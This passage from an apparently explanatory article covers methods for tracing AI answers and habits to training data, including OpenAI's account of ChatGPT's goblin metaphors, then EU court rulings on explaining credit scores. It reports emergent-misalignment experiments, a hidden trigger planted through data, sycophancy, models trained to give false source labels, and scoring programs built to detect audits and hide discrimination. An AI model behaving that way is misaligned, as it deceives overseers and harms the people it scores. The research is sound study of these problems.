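This proves that the exact phrase was in the training data. It doesn't prove that the claim is true, because the page could be wrong. It also doesn't prove that the page caused the answer. As with the old refusal letter in the bank example, the model would very probably give the same answer without the listed documents, because many other pages about such a famous landmark must give the date. Most of those pages would not appear in the list, because they use the event's usual name, the "World's Fair", and so don't contain the exact phrase, even if the model learned the fact from them.

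Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of an answer, or as citations for it. Their mathematics example shows why. OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 American competition. One line of its working calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and that line appears verbatim in the data from the later training stages. The model had been trained on this line, but it may still have calculated the number, as it would have to for a new problem.

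Rewording is a bigger problem for the search in computer code, where a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on extracts of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On extracts longer than 15 tokens, it fell 29.7 to 45.3 points behind on a 100-point score for how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share.

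A decision may contain hardly any wording to match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. If agent 2 in the bank's pipeline returns only "high risk", finding those two words in the training data doesn't explain the decision, because countless documents contain them.

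Shared wording could still be a useful guide to influence, and OLMoTrace's developers chose it partly on that assumption. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*. For each of 100 answers, they ranked 100,000 documents by shared wording, using BM25, and again by estimated influence, using EK-FAC, the method that Grosse and colleagues used. The two top-100 lists had 11 documents in common on average, compared with 0.1 expected by chance, so the methods clearly agree to some extent, but most of the documents differ. For a question about opening locked doors, a text about Scrum, a way of managing software projects, ranked third with BM25 and 9,772nd with EK-FAC.

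Anders and colleagues suggest refining a BM25 shortlist with the EK-FAC influence estimate, much as Grosse and colleagues first tried. This would save much time, since EK-FAC took about an hour on 16 graphics processors for each answer. But when they used BM25 to tell the most influential documents from random ones, it ranked the influential document higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A BM25 shortlist would therefore leave out many of the documents that EK-FAC is supposed to find. EK-FAC is also only an estimate, so the disagreement does not show which ranking is more accurate.

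### Training a model to label its sources

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) builds the tracing into the model during training. It gives each dataset a label and trains the model on two versions of every example. One version is the ordinary question and answer. The other adds a debug marker before the question and the dataset's label after the answer. A developer who later adds the marker to a question gets an answer with a label, while ordinary users see only the answer.

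They tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3 and Qwen-3, using five datasets that covered invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, unsafe requests and multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge (WMDP). On new questions from the same datasets, the label matched the right dataset 95.9% of the time for Llama-3 and 95.7% for Qwen-3, averaged over the five. BM25 was correct 58.0% and 57.2% of the time, and a separate classifier with 1 billion parameters was correct 98.0% and 98.6% of the time.

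The classifier reads only text and has no access to the larger model's parameters. Its score means that the five datasets are easy to tell apart, so a model could learn to label them by subject without any record of where it learned the answer. The WMDP results support this reading. The label was WMDP every time, but WMDP can hardly have taught Qwen-3 most of the answers, because the model answered 77.1% of those questions correctly before this training and 78.2% after it.

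Mo and colleagues ran harder tests, but these leave the same doubt. In one, they reworded the questions about invented authors, and both models gave the right label every time. But the right label was the same for every question in that test, and a model could identify it from the subject alone. In another test, each question needed facts from two labelled sources. The researchers sampled ten outputs per question and counted a success if both labels appeared among them, with no penalty for wrong labels. Both models succeeded on more than 99.5% of questions but answered only 30% and 21% of them correctly.

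Until somebody retrains the model without one of the datasets, it is best to treat a label as a good guess about which dataset an answer resembles. The guess can still help a developer decide which dataset to inspect. Nobody can add the labels to a model that has finished training. Mo and colleagues do not know whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources, and they warn that somebody could deliberately train a model to give false labels.

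### Comparing representations

A representation is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Comparing these lists can find a reworded source that a search for exact phrases would miss. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used this method in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. They divided the training corpus into about 11 billion chunks and used a separate, smaller model to turn each chunk into 1,024 numbers. They compressed each list from 4,096 bytes to 64, and the whole index takes up 808 gigabytes.

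To trace an answer, the program splits it into chunks and averages Steerling's internal representation of each chunk into a list of 4,096 numbers. A small network converts each list into the 1,024-number form used by the index, and the program returns the training chunks whose lists are closest.

Madsen and colleagues say they do not estimate the effect of removing a chunk, and call the method a scalable proxy for influence. When they searched the index for 1,000 of its own chunks, 96.8% of them appeared among their own top ten results. This is a good result for the compression, but the queries were copies of training text, so the test skipped the difficult part. A real query starts from Steerling's representation of a new answer and has to go through the conversion.

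*DataDignity*, a Microsoft study, gives a better idea of how hard it is to find the right source. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used language models to help write 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about invented subjects, then continued pretraining nine models on them. They asked the models questions whose answers were in the articles. For each article, they also made decoys that kept the subject and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. A method succeeded if it ranked the true article, or a version with the same facts, in its top ten.

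They compared eleven existing search methods with a ranking program they had trained on answers with known sources. The figures are success rates averaged over the nine models. The middle column shows the result of the best of the eleven methods for each combination of model and question type.

| How they asked the question | Best existing search method | Trained ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
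| With many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |

Most of the eleven methods compare representations, as Steerling's index does, but they take them from general-purpose text models. Even for direct questions, the best of them missed the source 44% of the time, in a collection roughly a million times smaller than OLMo's. Methods based on overlapping words found almost nothing for the two models with detailed results. These methods compared the overall vocabulary of a short answer with that of a long article, and the two have little in common even when the article is the source, so this result is consistent with the good results for word matching in Yu and colleagues' planted tests.

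The trained program did much better, but it learned from thousands of answers with known sources, which nobody has for an ordinary pretraining corpus. The researchers caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, but doesn't prove that the document caused it.

### What an outsider can do

All these methods require access to the training data. OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider holds the full corpus, so a company could index its data privately and let an auditor submit answers for tracing. The auditor would have to trust that the index was complete. Liu and colleagues point out that a search tool makes copyrighted text, personal information and toxic material in the data easier to find, which gives companies a reason not to offer one.

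Without an index, an outsider can search the web. Google's Gemini app can highlight parts of an answer and show similar results from Google Search. This is useful for checking a claim, but the live web differs from the data that trained Gemini. A page found in OLMo's published corpus may well be in another company's corpus too, because developers collect much of the same web text, but the match can't confirm it. European law requires a public summary of training data, but the summary is too general to connect an answer with a document.

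Somebody who suspects that a company trained a model on a particular text can give the model the opening of that text and see whether it continues word for word. A long, exact continuation of an obscure text is strong evidence that the model trained on a copy. If the model fails to continue the text, that is only weak evidence that it didn't, because models cannot reproduce most of what they train on. Data owners who plan ahead can put hidden marks in their material before they publish it and later test a model for traces of the marks. Mo and colleagues note that such marks, known as radioactive data, can reveal only whether the material was in the training data, and cannot link it to a particular answer.

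## Tracing a habit to the training that rewarded it

Late in 2025, ChatGPT began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes users who came across a "sensible little goblin" and ovens that were "filthy little goblins". Training on web text that mentions goblins is enough to explain one such answer, but not why the word kept turning up in conversations about other things. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the habit mainly to a reward the company had used in reinforcement learning.

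### How OpenAI found the reward

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, which led the company to count its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming at the time. The habit grew when the model changed, but the counts can't identify which part of its training was responsible.

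A bigger rise followed with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI split the count by personality, a set of hidden instructions that ChatGPT places before the user's message. The "Nerdy" personality told the model, among other things, to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response without it. A fashion picked up from the web should have spread the mentions more evenly. But the counts alone don't establish that training was the cause, because the instructions themselves invite whimsical metaphors, as OpenAI concedes. OpenAI suspected that training for the personality was amplifying the effect, because goblin mentions became more common with each model.

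To test that suspicion, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. But the answers still differ in other ways. One that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. A counterfactual test would replace "little goblin" with "little nuisance" in an answer and score it again. OpenAI reports no such test, although it would take very little computation. This matters less than it might because reinforcement learning makes whatever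 the high-scoring answers contain more likely, whether or not the reward responded to that word.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so it didn't by itself explain the goblins elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. This fits the idea that the habit spread from one setting to the other, but some other part of the training could have raised both. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the model again without the Nerdy reward. It doesn't report doing this, and says only that the evidence "suggests" a transfer.

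*Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog article, gives figures that fit this less well. It reports that goblin use rose by 3,881.4% under the Nerdy personality and fell by 3.2% under the default one between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The text of OpenAI's post doesn't include these numbers, so they are uncertain. If they are right, the habit had barely reached the default personality by GPT-5.4.

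OpenAI thinks reused answers helped spread the habit. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Once the reward had made mentions of goblins more common, more of them would enter the fine-tuning data, and the model would learn to produce them even without the reward. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. As with a match in OLMoTrace, finding these examples doesn't show how much they affected the model.

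In mid-March, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. This changed the model's input rather than its training. It confirms that the personality's instructions prompted many of the mentions, but doesn't show whether the reward had taught the model to respond to those instructions with goblins. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. Training a model this way would test the causal claim, but it couldn't separate the effects of the two changes, and the post gives no results from such a model.

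GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. This is the best evidence that the habit had spread, because the Nerdy instructions cannot explain it. The two models surely differ in many other ways, though. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex forbidding the model to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model's parameters.

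### What outsiders could check

Wired reported the instruction on 28 April 2026, as Mother Jones notes, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day. Meanwhile, others had begun to investigate, including Arena, a site where people compare models. Arena counted creature words in its own traffic and confirmed that newer GPT models used them more. This is independent evidence that the habit was real, because Arena gave the models no instruction about goblins.

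*goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reached a different result. Its author put short questions to five GPT models, ten times each. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and it mentioned no goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The author took this as evidence against training with human feedback as the cause, and leaned towards coding work as the trigger. OpenAI then attributed the goblins to rewards in training. The tests probably failed because the author looked for goblins as a subject, while users had been seeing them as metaphors in answers about other topics.

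Anyone can now look for the habit directly, because OpenAI published a command that runs Codex without the instruction. But the causal argument depends on the reward scores, the answers written in training and the fine-tuning data, which only OpenAI has. Outsiders can't verify the 76.2% figure or find out how many datasets the company audited or how much higher the creature answers scored.

### Why a habit is harder to trace than an answer

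The influence formula requires a definite output, such as the probability of one answer. A habit, however, appears in thousands of answers that may have little wording in common. It can also grow from thousands of rewards that each change the model slightly, so removing any one of them may make no measurable difference. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) similarly found that no small subset of the training examples was critical for the concepts that networks learn to recognise.

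In reinforcement learning, the model also writes the training text during training, and each update changes how it writes the next batch. Researchers call each answer a rollout. If they delete an early rollout and train again, the model will write different rollouts from then on, so they can't hold the rest of the data constant. Nobody can search the rollouts afterwards unless the developer saved them.

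Chance can determine which habit a model learns. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters 60 times, with the same starting parameters and the same prompts in the same order. The reward was the model's own rating of its answers, given in reply to one of two questions. One run produced a model that claimed human-like feelings, another produced a Party loyalist, and another produced a model that wrote a stream of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project, and letting a model reward itself probably makes the runs diverge more than a fixed reward would. Still, an explanation of why one run produced its habit might not apply to another run.

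Much of the related research is meant to improve training rather than to explain a finished model's habit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) lists 69 papers on credit assignment, the problem of working out which tokens or steps in a rollout led to the reward. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses approximate attribution to filter rollouts.

### Starting from a direction inside the model

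An investigator could apply the influence formula to one answer that shows the habit, but the result would depend heavily on that answer's wording. In *Concept Influence*, for example, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on offensive opinions. When asked about revenge, the model gave advice on buying a weapon and added remarks about identity checks, privacy and free speech. Standard influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while their method traced it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

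The method replaces the answer with a concept. Let a be the activations of one layer, meaning its representation of a text. Researchers can often find a direction v, a fixed list of numbers of the same length, such that the product v · a is high when the text shows a certain trait and low when it doesn't. One way to find it is to compare the activations for texts with and without the trait. Kowal and colleagues then use the ordinary influence formula with

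f(θ) = v · a

in place of the probability of an answer. A training example with a positive influence is one that strengthens the trait, whatever words it uses.

This takes as long as a standard influence function: 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161, not counting the preparation of the inverse Hessian. The twentyfold speed-up that the paper advertises comes from a much cruder version. If we leave out the Hessian and ignore how the parameters affect the activations, the formula reduces roughly to

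v · (a for the training answer − a for the model's own answer)

This version, Projection Difference, took 142 seconds, mostly to generate the model's own answers. Vector Filter drops the second term as well and took 57 seconds. If a piece of bad medical advice scores 5 for malice, Vector Filter gives it a 5 regardless of what the model would have said. If the model's own answer already scores 5, Projection Difference gives the example a 0, which is more sensible because the model has little left to learn from it.

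They tested these methods by retraining models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each of four datasets was half harmless examples and half bad ones: offensive opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty arithmetic. Fine-tuning on such narrow material can make a model malicious in general, which is called emergent misalignment. The researchers ranked the examples by how much they contributed to a trait they called "evil", removed the highest-ranked, trained again and had another language model rate the result from 0 to 100. Removing those examples reduced the trait in every case, and Concept Influence worked best throughout. Training on only the highest-ranked examples strengthened the trait. With insecure code, the score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the selected examples.

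This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI's comparison, because the researchers changed the training data and measured the effect. It also shows that a small part of a dataset can have most of the effect, at least when the harmful half was written to be harmful. On a more ordinary collection of human-written conversations, the simplest method, Vector Filter, worked best. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised the "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 and a score for following instructions from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest raised the "evil" score to 0.8 and the instruction-following score to the same 67.

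The fast methods became unreliable when the training examples didn't resemble the trait. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the faulty arithmetic that made a model malicious, a case where an investigator most needs help. In most of the tests, the researchers also had to choose the trait in advance, and nobody would have looked for a goblin direction before noticing the goblins. Kowal and colleagues report one exception, where features that a program had found inside the models identified data that planted a hidden trigger, without anyone specifying the trigger. All of the retraining tests used supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, so they don't show whether the method works on rollouts.

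### Planting a habit and looking for its source

BehaviorTrace, a set of tests released in October 2026, examines whether attribution methods can trace a habit to the training that rewarded it. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer prompts containing the invented word "frobnitz" with a second invented word, "QZXBT". A short round of fine-tuning on ten examples introduced the association. The model then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should identify the rollouts that received the bonus.

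Nautiyal first checked that the bonus had an effect. In three earlier, closely matched runs, retraining without the rewarded rollouts cut the share of test prompts that produced QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Leaving out the same number of random rollouts did not change the share.

He then ranked the rollouts with several influence-type methods, which compare the gradient of each training step with the gradient for producing QZXBT. As a control, he also ranked them by gradient size alone. The table shows what share of each ranking's top N rollouts had earned the bonus, where N is the total number that had earned it.

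| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best influence-type method | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The control, which uses gradient size alone, scores 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beats the influence-type methods in two of the three runs. Without it, those methods would look successful, because they score more than four times chance.

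The explanation lies in the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It has the model write several rollouts for each prompt, here four, and gives each a weight:

weight = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one of four rollouts earns a reward of 8 and the others earn 0. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 3.46, so the weights are 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the rest. A reward of 1 instead of 8 would give the same weights. If all four earn the same reward, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The bonus made rewards differ within groups, so the steps that included it tended to have large gradients, which is why the control found them. Among the early steps in which the model did learn, every method performed about as well as random choice. They could hardly have done much better,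 because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient.

Nautiyal therefore computed a separate gradient for each rollout. His logs held coded fingerprints of the original rollouts instead of their text, so he had to generate new ones from a saved copy of the model. He measured how often a method ranked a rollout with QZXBT above one from the same group without it, where guessing gives 50%. By then the model produced QZXBT so readily that the rollouts without it were the ones it assigned low probability, and ranking by probability alone did at least as well as any gradient method. After he corrected for this, the influence-type method scored 49%, 62% and 63% in the three runs, and gradient size scored 73%, 52% and 74%, so a single run could have made either method look like a success or a failure. A fresh batch of rollouts from the second model lowered the influence-type method's 62% to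 53%, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

One signal held in all three runs. When Nautiyal took the gradient of the QZXBT token alone, it pointed in a similar direction to a target gradient built from places where the model had really used the word. The similarity was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When the target was instead built by putting QZXBT at the start of a reply, the similarity was close to zero or negative. In a whole rollout, the gradients of the other words outweigh those of the few tokens that matter, much as in Yu and colleagues' tests. However, finding that two gradients for the same word are similar falls well short of identifying the rollouts that taught the model to use it, and Nautiyal presents the result as a lead to follow up.

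One independent researcher ran the study, using one small model, one algorithm and one invented word. He tested only one influence-type method on individual rollouts, at a single point in training. Larger models or other algorithms may behave differently. The results are more convincing as a warning about how to test attribution than as proof that it can't work in reinforcement learning.

The planted habit was also unusually easy to trace by other means. Nautiyal acknowledges that searching the rollouts for QZXBT and checking their rewards would have found the source almost perfectly. OpenAI traced its own case in much the same way, by searching for "goblin" and comparing scores. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has no such word to search for. Nautiyal cites a 2026 study by Camila Blank and colleagues in which sycophancy was spread so widely through the training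 data that filtering it out meant discarding much of the data.

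## Explaining a credit refusal from the applicant's data

People who are refused a loan or a phone contract usually can't see the data or the rewards that trained the scoring model. But they know their own income, address and payment history, and in the EU they can ask how a computer used that information. The leading case on this right began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

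### The wrong score

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that anything more than it had already told her was a trade secret. It had sent her a score and explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court found this information inadequate. D&B disclosed nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, considered that D&B had done enough. CK then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court.

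The Vienna court noticed that the operator had refused CK because of bad credit standing, although the score D&B had sent her showed very good standing. Even a perfect explanation of that score would therefore not have explained the refusal. The court appointed an expert, who wanted D&B to disclose the personal data it had used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check D&B's answer.

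CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. D&B had not itself refused the contract, but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score counts as such a decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right for some high-risk systems.

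### What an explanation must contain

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much D&B had to disclose. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, and they can hardly do that without knowing the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it applied to the person's data, so that she can tell which data it used. It must do this even if the calculation is complicated. If there really were two scores, D&B must also explain why they differed.

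The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a simple explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because most people could not understand either.

In *Explaining credit scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) doubt that the judges helped consumers. A consumer who doesn't understand a formula could give it to an expert, who could audit the score or help her sue. They read the judgment as denying her that option. That reading may go too far, since the judges held only that a formula by itself doesn't meet the duty to explain, which leaves a national court some room to order its disclosure as well.

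A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the expert's list of scores. A judge could therefore check D&B's account against the list without showing CK the list. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

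### Who can ask, and for what

In November 2025, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, Germany, specified what SCHUFA must do under these principles. TeamBank had refused a man a €5,000 loan in 2018 after SCHUFA gave him a score of 85.96% on a scale made for that bank's loans. The bank classed this as a "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of his missing a payment. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the court held that SCHUFA must name the data it used, rank them by their influence on the score and explain how changing the data would alter the score. SCHUFA may keep the formula secret. The court gave permission to appeal.

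Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can ask for an explanation. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. The lower court found that a bad score could lead the company to refuse payment by instalments automatically, and upheld an order that the credit agency explain the score. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that any particular automated decision had affected him.

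A customer may find it hard to show that a score led to her refusal, because the shop may not have told her. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a German regional court ruling, presumed that a company that pays for a score relies on it unless somebody proves otherwise. OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), a higher court's ruling, was stricter and required a claimant who wanted to stop the scoring altogether to show that a decision had depended on the score.

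The Austrian court decided a second scoring case on the same day. As reported in PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the court held that general economic statistics used to calculate a score are not the applicant's personal data, so the ordinary right of access doesn't cover them. It left open whether a company must disclose them under Article 15(1)(h).

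### Dividing a score between income and arrears

Producing the ranking that the Wiesbaden court demanded requires a way to measure influence. The best-known measure is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the participants. Researchers have since treated an applicant's data, and even the agents in a pipeline, as the participants.

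Suppose an applicant has a low income and arrears on an old bill, and a credit agency's program gives the following scores:

| What the program takes into account | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither (the baseline) | 60 |
| Low income only | 50 |
| Arrears only | 45 |
| Both | 30 |

Together they cost her 30 points, but how much each costs depends on the order in which we add them. If we add income first, the score falls by 10, from 60 to 50, and the arrears then take off another 20. If we add the arrears first, they take off 15, and income takes off the other 15. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

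income: (−10 − 15) / 2 = −12.5

arrears: (−20 − 15) / 2 = −17.5

With n features, let v(S) be the score when the program takes into account only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the example, it is ½ for both sets.

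The values always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline, here −30, so a letter to the customer can account for every point. The method also gives equal values to features that have the same effect in every combination, and 0 to a feature that never changes the score.

A real scoring program usually can't run with the income left blank. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, fills the gap with values from other people, often those in the training data, and averages the resulting scores. The number of combinations of known and blank features doubles with each added feature. A computer can easily work through the 4,096 combinations for twelve features, but for 250 features the number of combinations has 76 digits. For models with many features, SHAP therefore has to estimate each feature's contribution or use the model's structure to simplify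 the calculation.

### The smallest change that would have led to acceptance

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision. Suppose the phone operator in the example accepts anyone with a score of at least 50. Without the arrears, the applicant would have scored 50 and got the contract. With a normal income but the same arrears, she would have scored 45 and still been turned down. The explanation is therefore "we would have accepted you if you had not been in arrears".

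This depends on the pass mark. At 45, either change would have been enough, and at 55 she would have needed both. The Shapley values are −12.5 and −17.5 in all three cases, because they explain the score rather than the refusal.

Langenbucher and Bauer take the CJEU's remark about changes in the data as a reference to counterfactual explanations, and the wording fits them much better than it fits Shapley values. "Income: −12.5" doesn't describe any change that CK could make or dispute. In the example, a normal income would have added 15 points, or 10 if she had no arrears, but never 12.5. Counterfactual explanations also reveal less about the model as a whole, which weakens any trade-secret objection.

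They can also help expose errors. In the earlier example of the loan refused by three agents, the bank had read a fortnightly wage of €1,950 as monthly income. If the bank wrote, "We would have approved the loan if you earned €2,600 a month instead of €1,950", the applicant, who earns about €4,225 a month, would see the mistake at once. She would not see it in a letter that gave only the points she lost for income. She could also find the wrong figure by requesting her data, a right the GDPR guarantees separately.

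But a single counterfactual includes only the data that would have to change. The phone customer can't learn from the letter about arrears that the program also used her income, or perhaps her sex and address, though the CJEU requires that she be able to tell which data it used. The company also has to decide what counts as the smallest change, for example whether €300 more income is a smaller change than one fewer unpaid bill. Langenbucher and Bauer warn that a company could choose the counterfactuals that make its decisions look best, and that nobody without access to the model could easily notice. They want a neutral body, probably a public one, to examine the model and produce standard explanations.

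The table of four scores would help the applicant more than either method, since it shows every relevant combination and anyone can read it. With more features, a company could list the data it used and show the effect of changing each item and a few important combinations of items. This would fit the judgment well, as long as the company ran the same program that produced the refusal.

### Objections to Shapley values

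#### The choice of comparison

Using a baseline of 60 means comparing the applicant with people who have normal incomes and no arrears. If the agency instead compares her with other people who have low incomes but no arrears, the baseline is 50, and her arrears account for all of the remaining 20-point gap, while her income accounts for none of it. Both calculations are correct. The company can choose the comparison that suits it, so it should at least tell the applicant whom it compared her with.

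#### Correlated features

Low income and arrears often go together. A simpler program might look only at arrears, giving 45 points to applicants who have them and 60 to everyone else. If half of all applicants have low incomes, and half of those applicants but no others have arrears, the average score is 56.25. An applicant with both then scores 11.25 points below average.

One version of the Shapley calculation fills in each missing value from applicants in general. It assigns 0 to income and −11.25 to arrears, which matches what the program does. Another version fills in missing values only from people who resemble the applicant in the remaining data. It assigns about −1.9 to income and −9.4 to arrears, although the program never reads income, because it measures what someone could guess about the score from knowing her income. The first version is clearly better suited to a right to know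 which data a company used.

However, the first version calculates the effect of arrears by having the program score hypothetical people with arrears and normal incomes. No applicants fit that description, so the real data can't show whether those scores are sensible.

#### Hiding a forbidden feature

A dishonest company could exploit these artificial cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built programs designed to detect them. The programs discriminated by race or sex when scoring real people but switched to a harmless rule when they detected an artificial case, so the explanations often pointed to the harmless rule. An investigator could avoid this problem by comparing the scores of real people, such as those on the list the Vienna expert wanted.

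A company can hide discrimination more simply, without special code, by removing ethnic origin from the data and keeping the postcode, which may reveal much the same thing. An accurate explanation will then give ethnic origin a value of 0. Somebody has to compare the scores of different ethnic groups to find the discrimination, because no explanation of a single score would show it.

#### Two models with the same explanation

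Suppose two programs, A and B, score applicants on income alone. The comparison group is two people who earn €1,000 and €3,000 a month, and the applicant earns €2,000. Program A gives incomes of €1,000, €2,000 and €3,000 scores of 40, 50 and 60, and program B gives them 60, 50 and 40. In both cases the applicant scores 50, which is also the comparison group's average, so the Shapley value of her income is 0. But earning more would raise her score with A and lower it with B. A method based on gradients, which measures how the score responds to a small change in income, would distinguish the two programs.

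With straight-line programs like these, the coincidence happens only because the applicant earns exactly the average. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proved that with flexible models, such as neural networks, the same coincidence can happen for practically any applicant. The theorem covers every method with two properties that SHAP has. The values must add up to the difference from the baseline, and where a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's value must depend only on that feature's effect. For any two ways a model might respond to small changes in a feature, there are two models that respond in those ways but for which the method gives the feature the same value. The value for income therefore can't, on its own, guarantee a better answer than a guess about whether more income would help.

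This is the worst case, and real models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They changed one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range, and tested how well each method's values predicted whether an increase would raise the output. SHAP did little better than chance. On simple tables of data, gradients and other methods based only on small changes could do better, but on images every method was close to guessing.

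SHAP was designed to explain why a score differs from the baseline, and it does this correctly in the example with A and B. But people read "income: 0" as meaning that income didn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew this kind of conclusion about the rules for admitting patients. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with changed inputs, which is close to what the CJEU suggested.

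#### Rankings that change with the model

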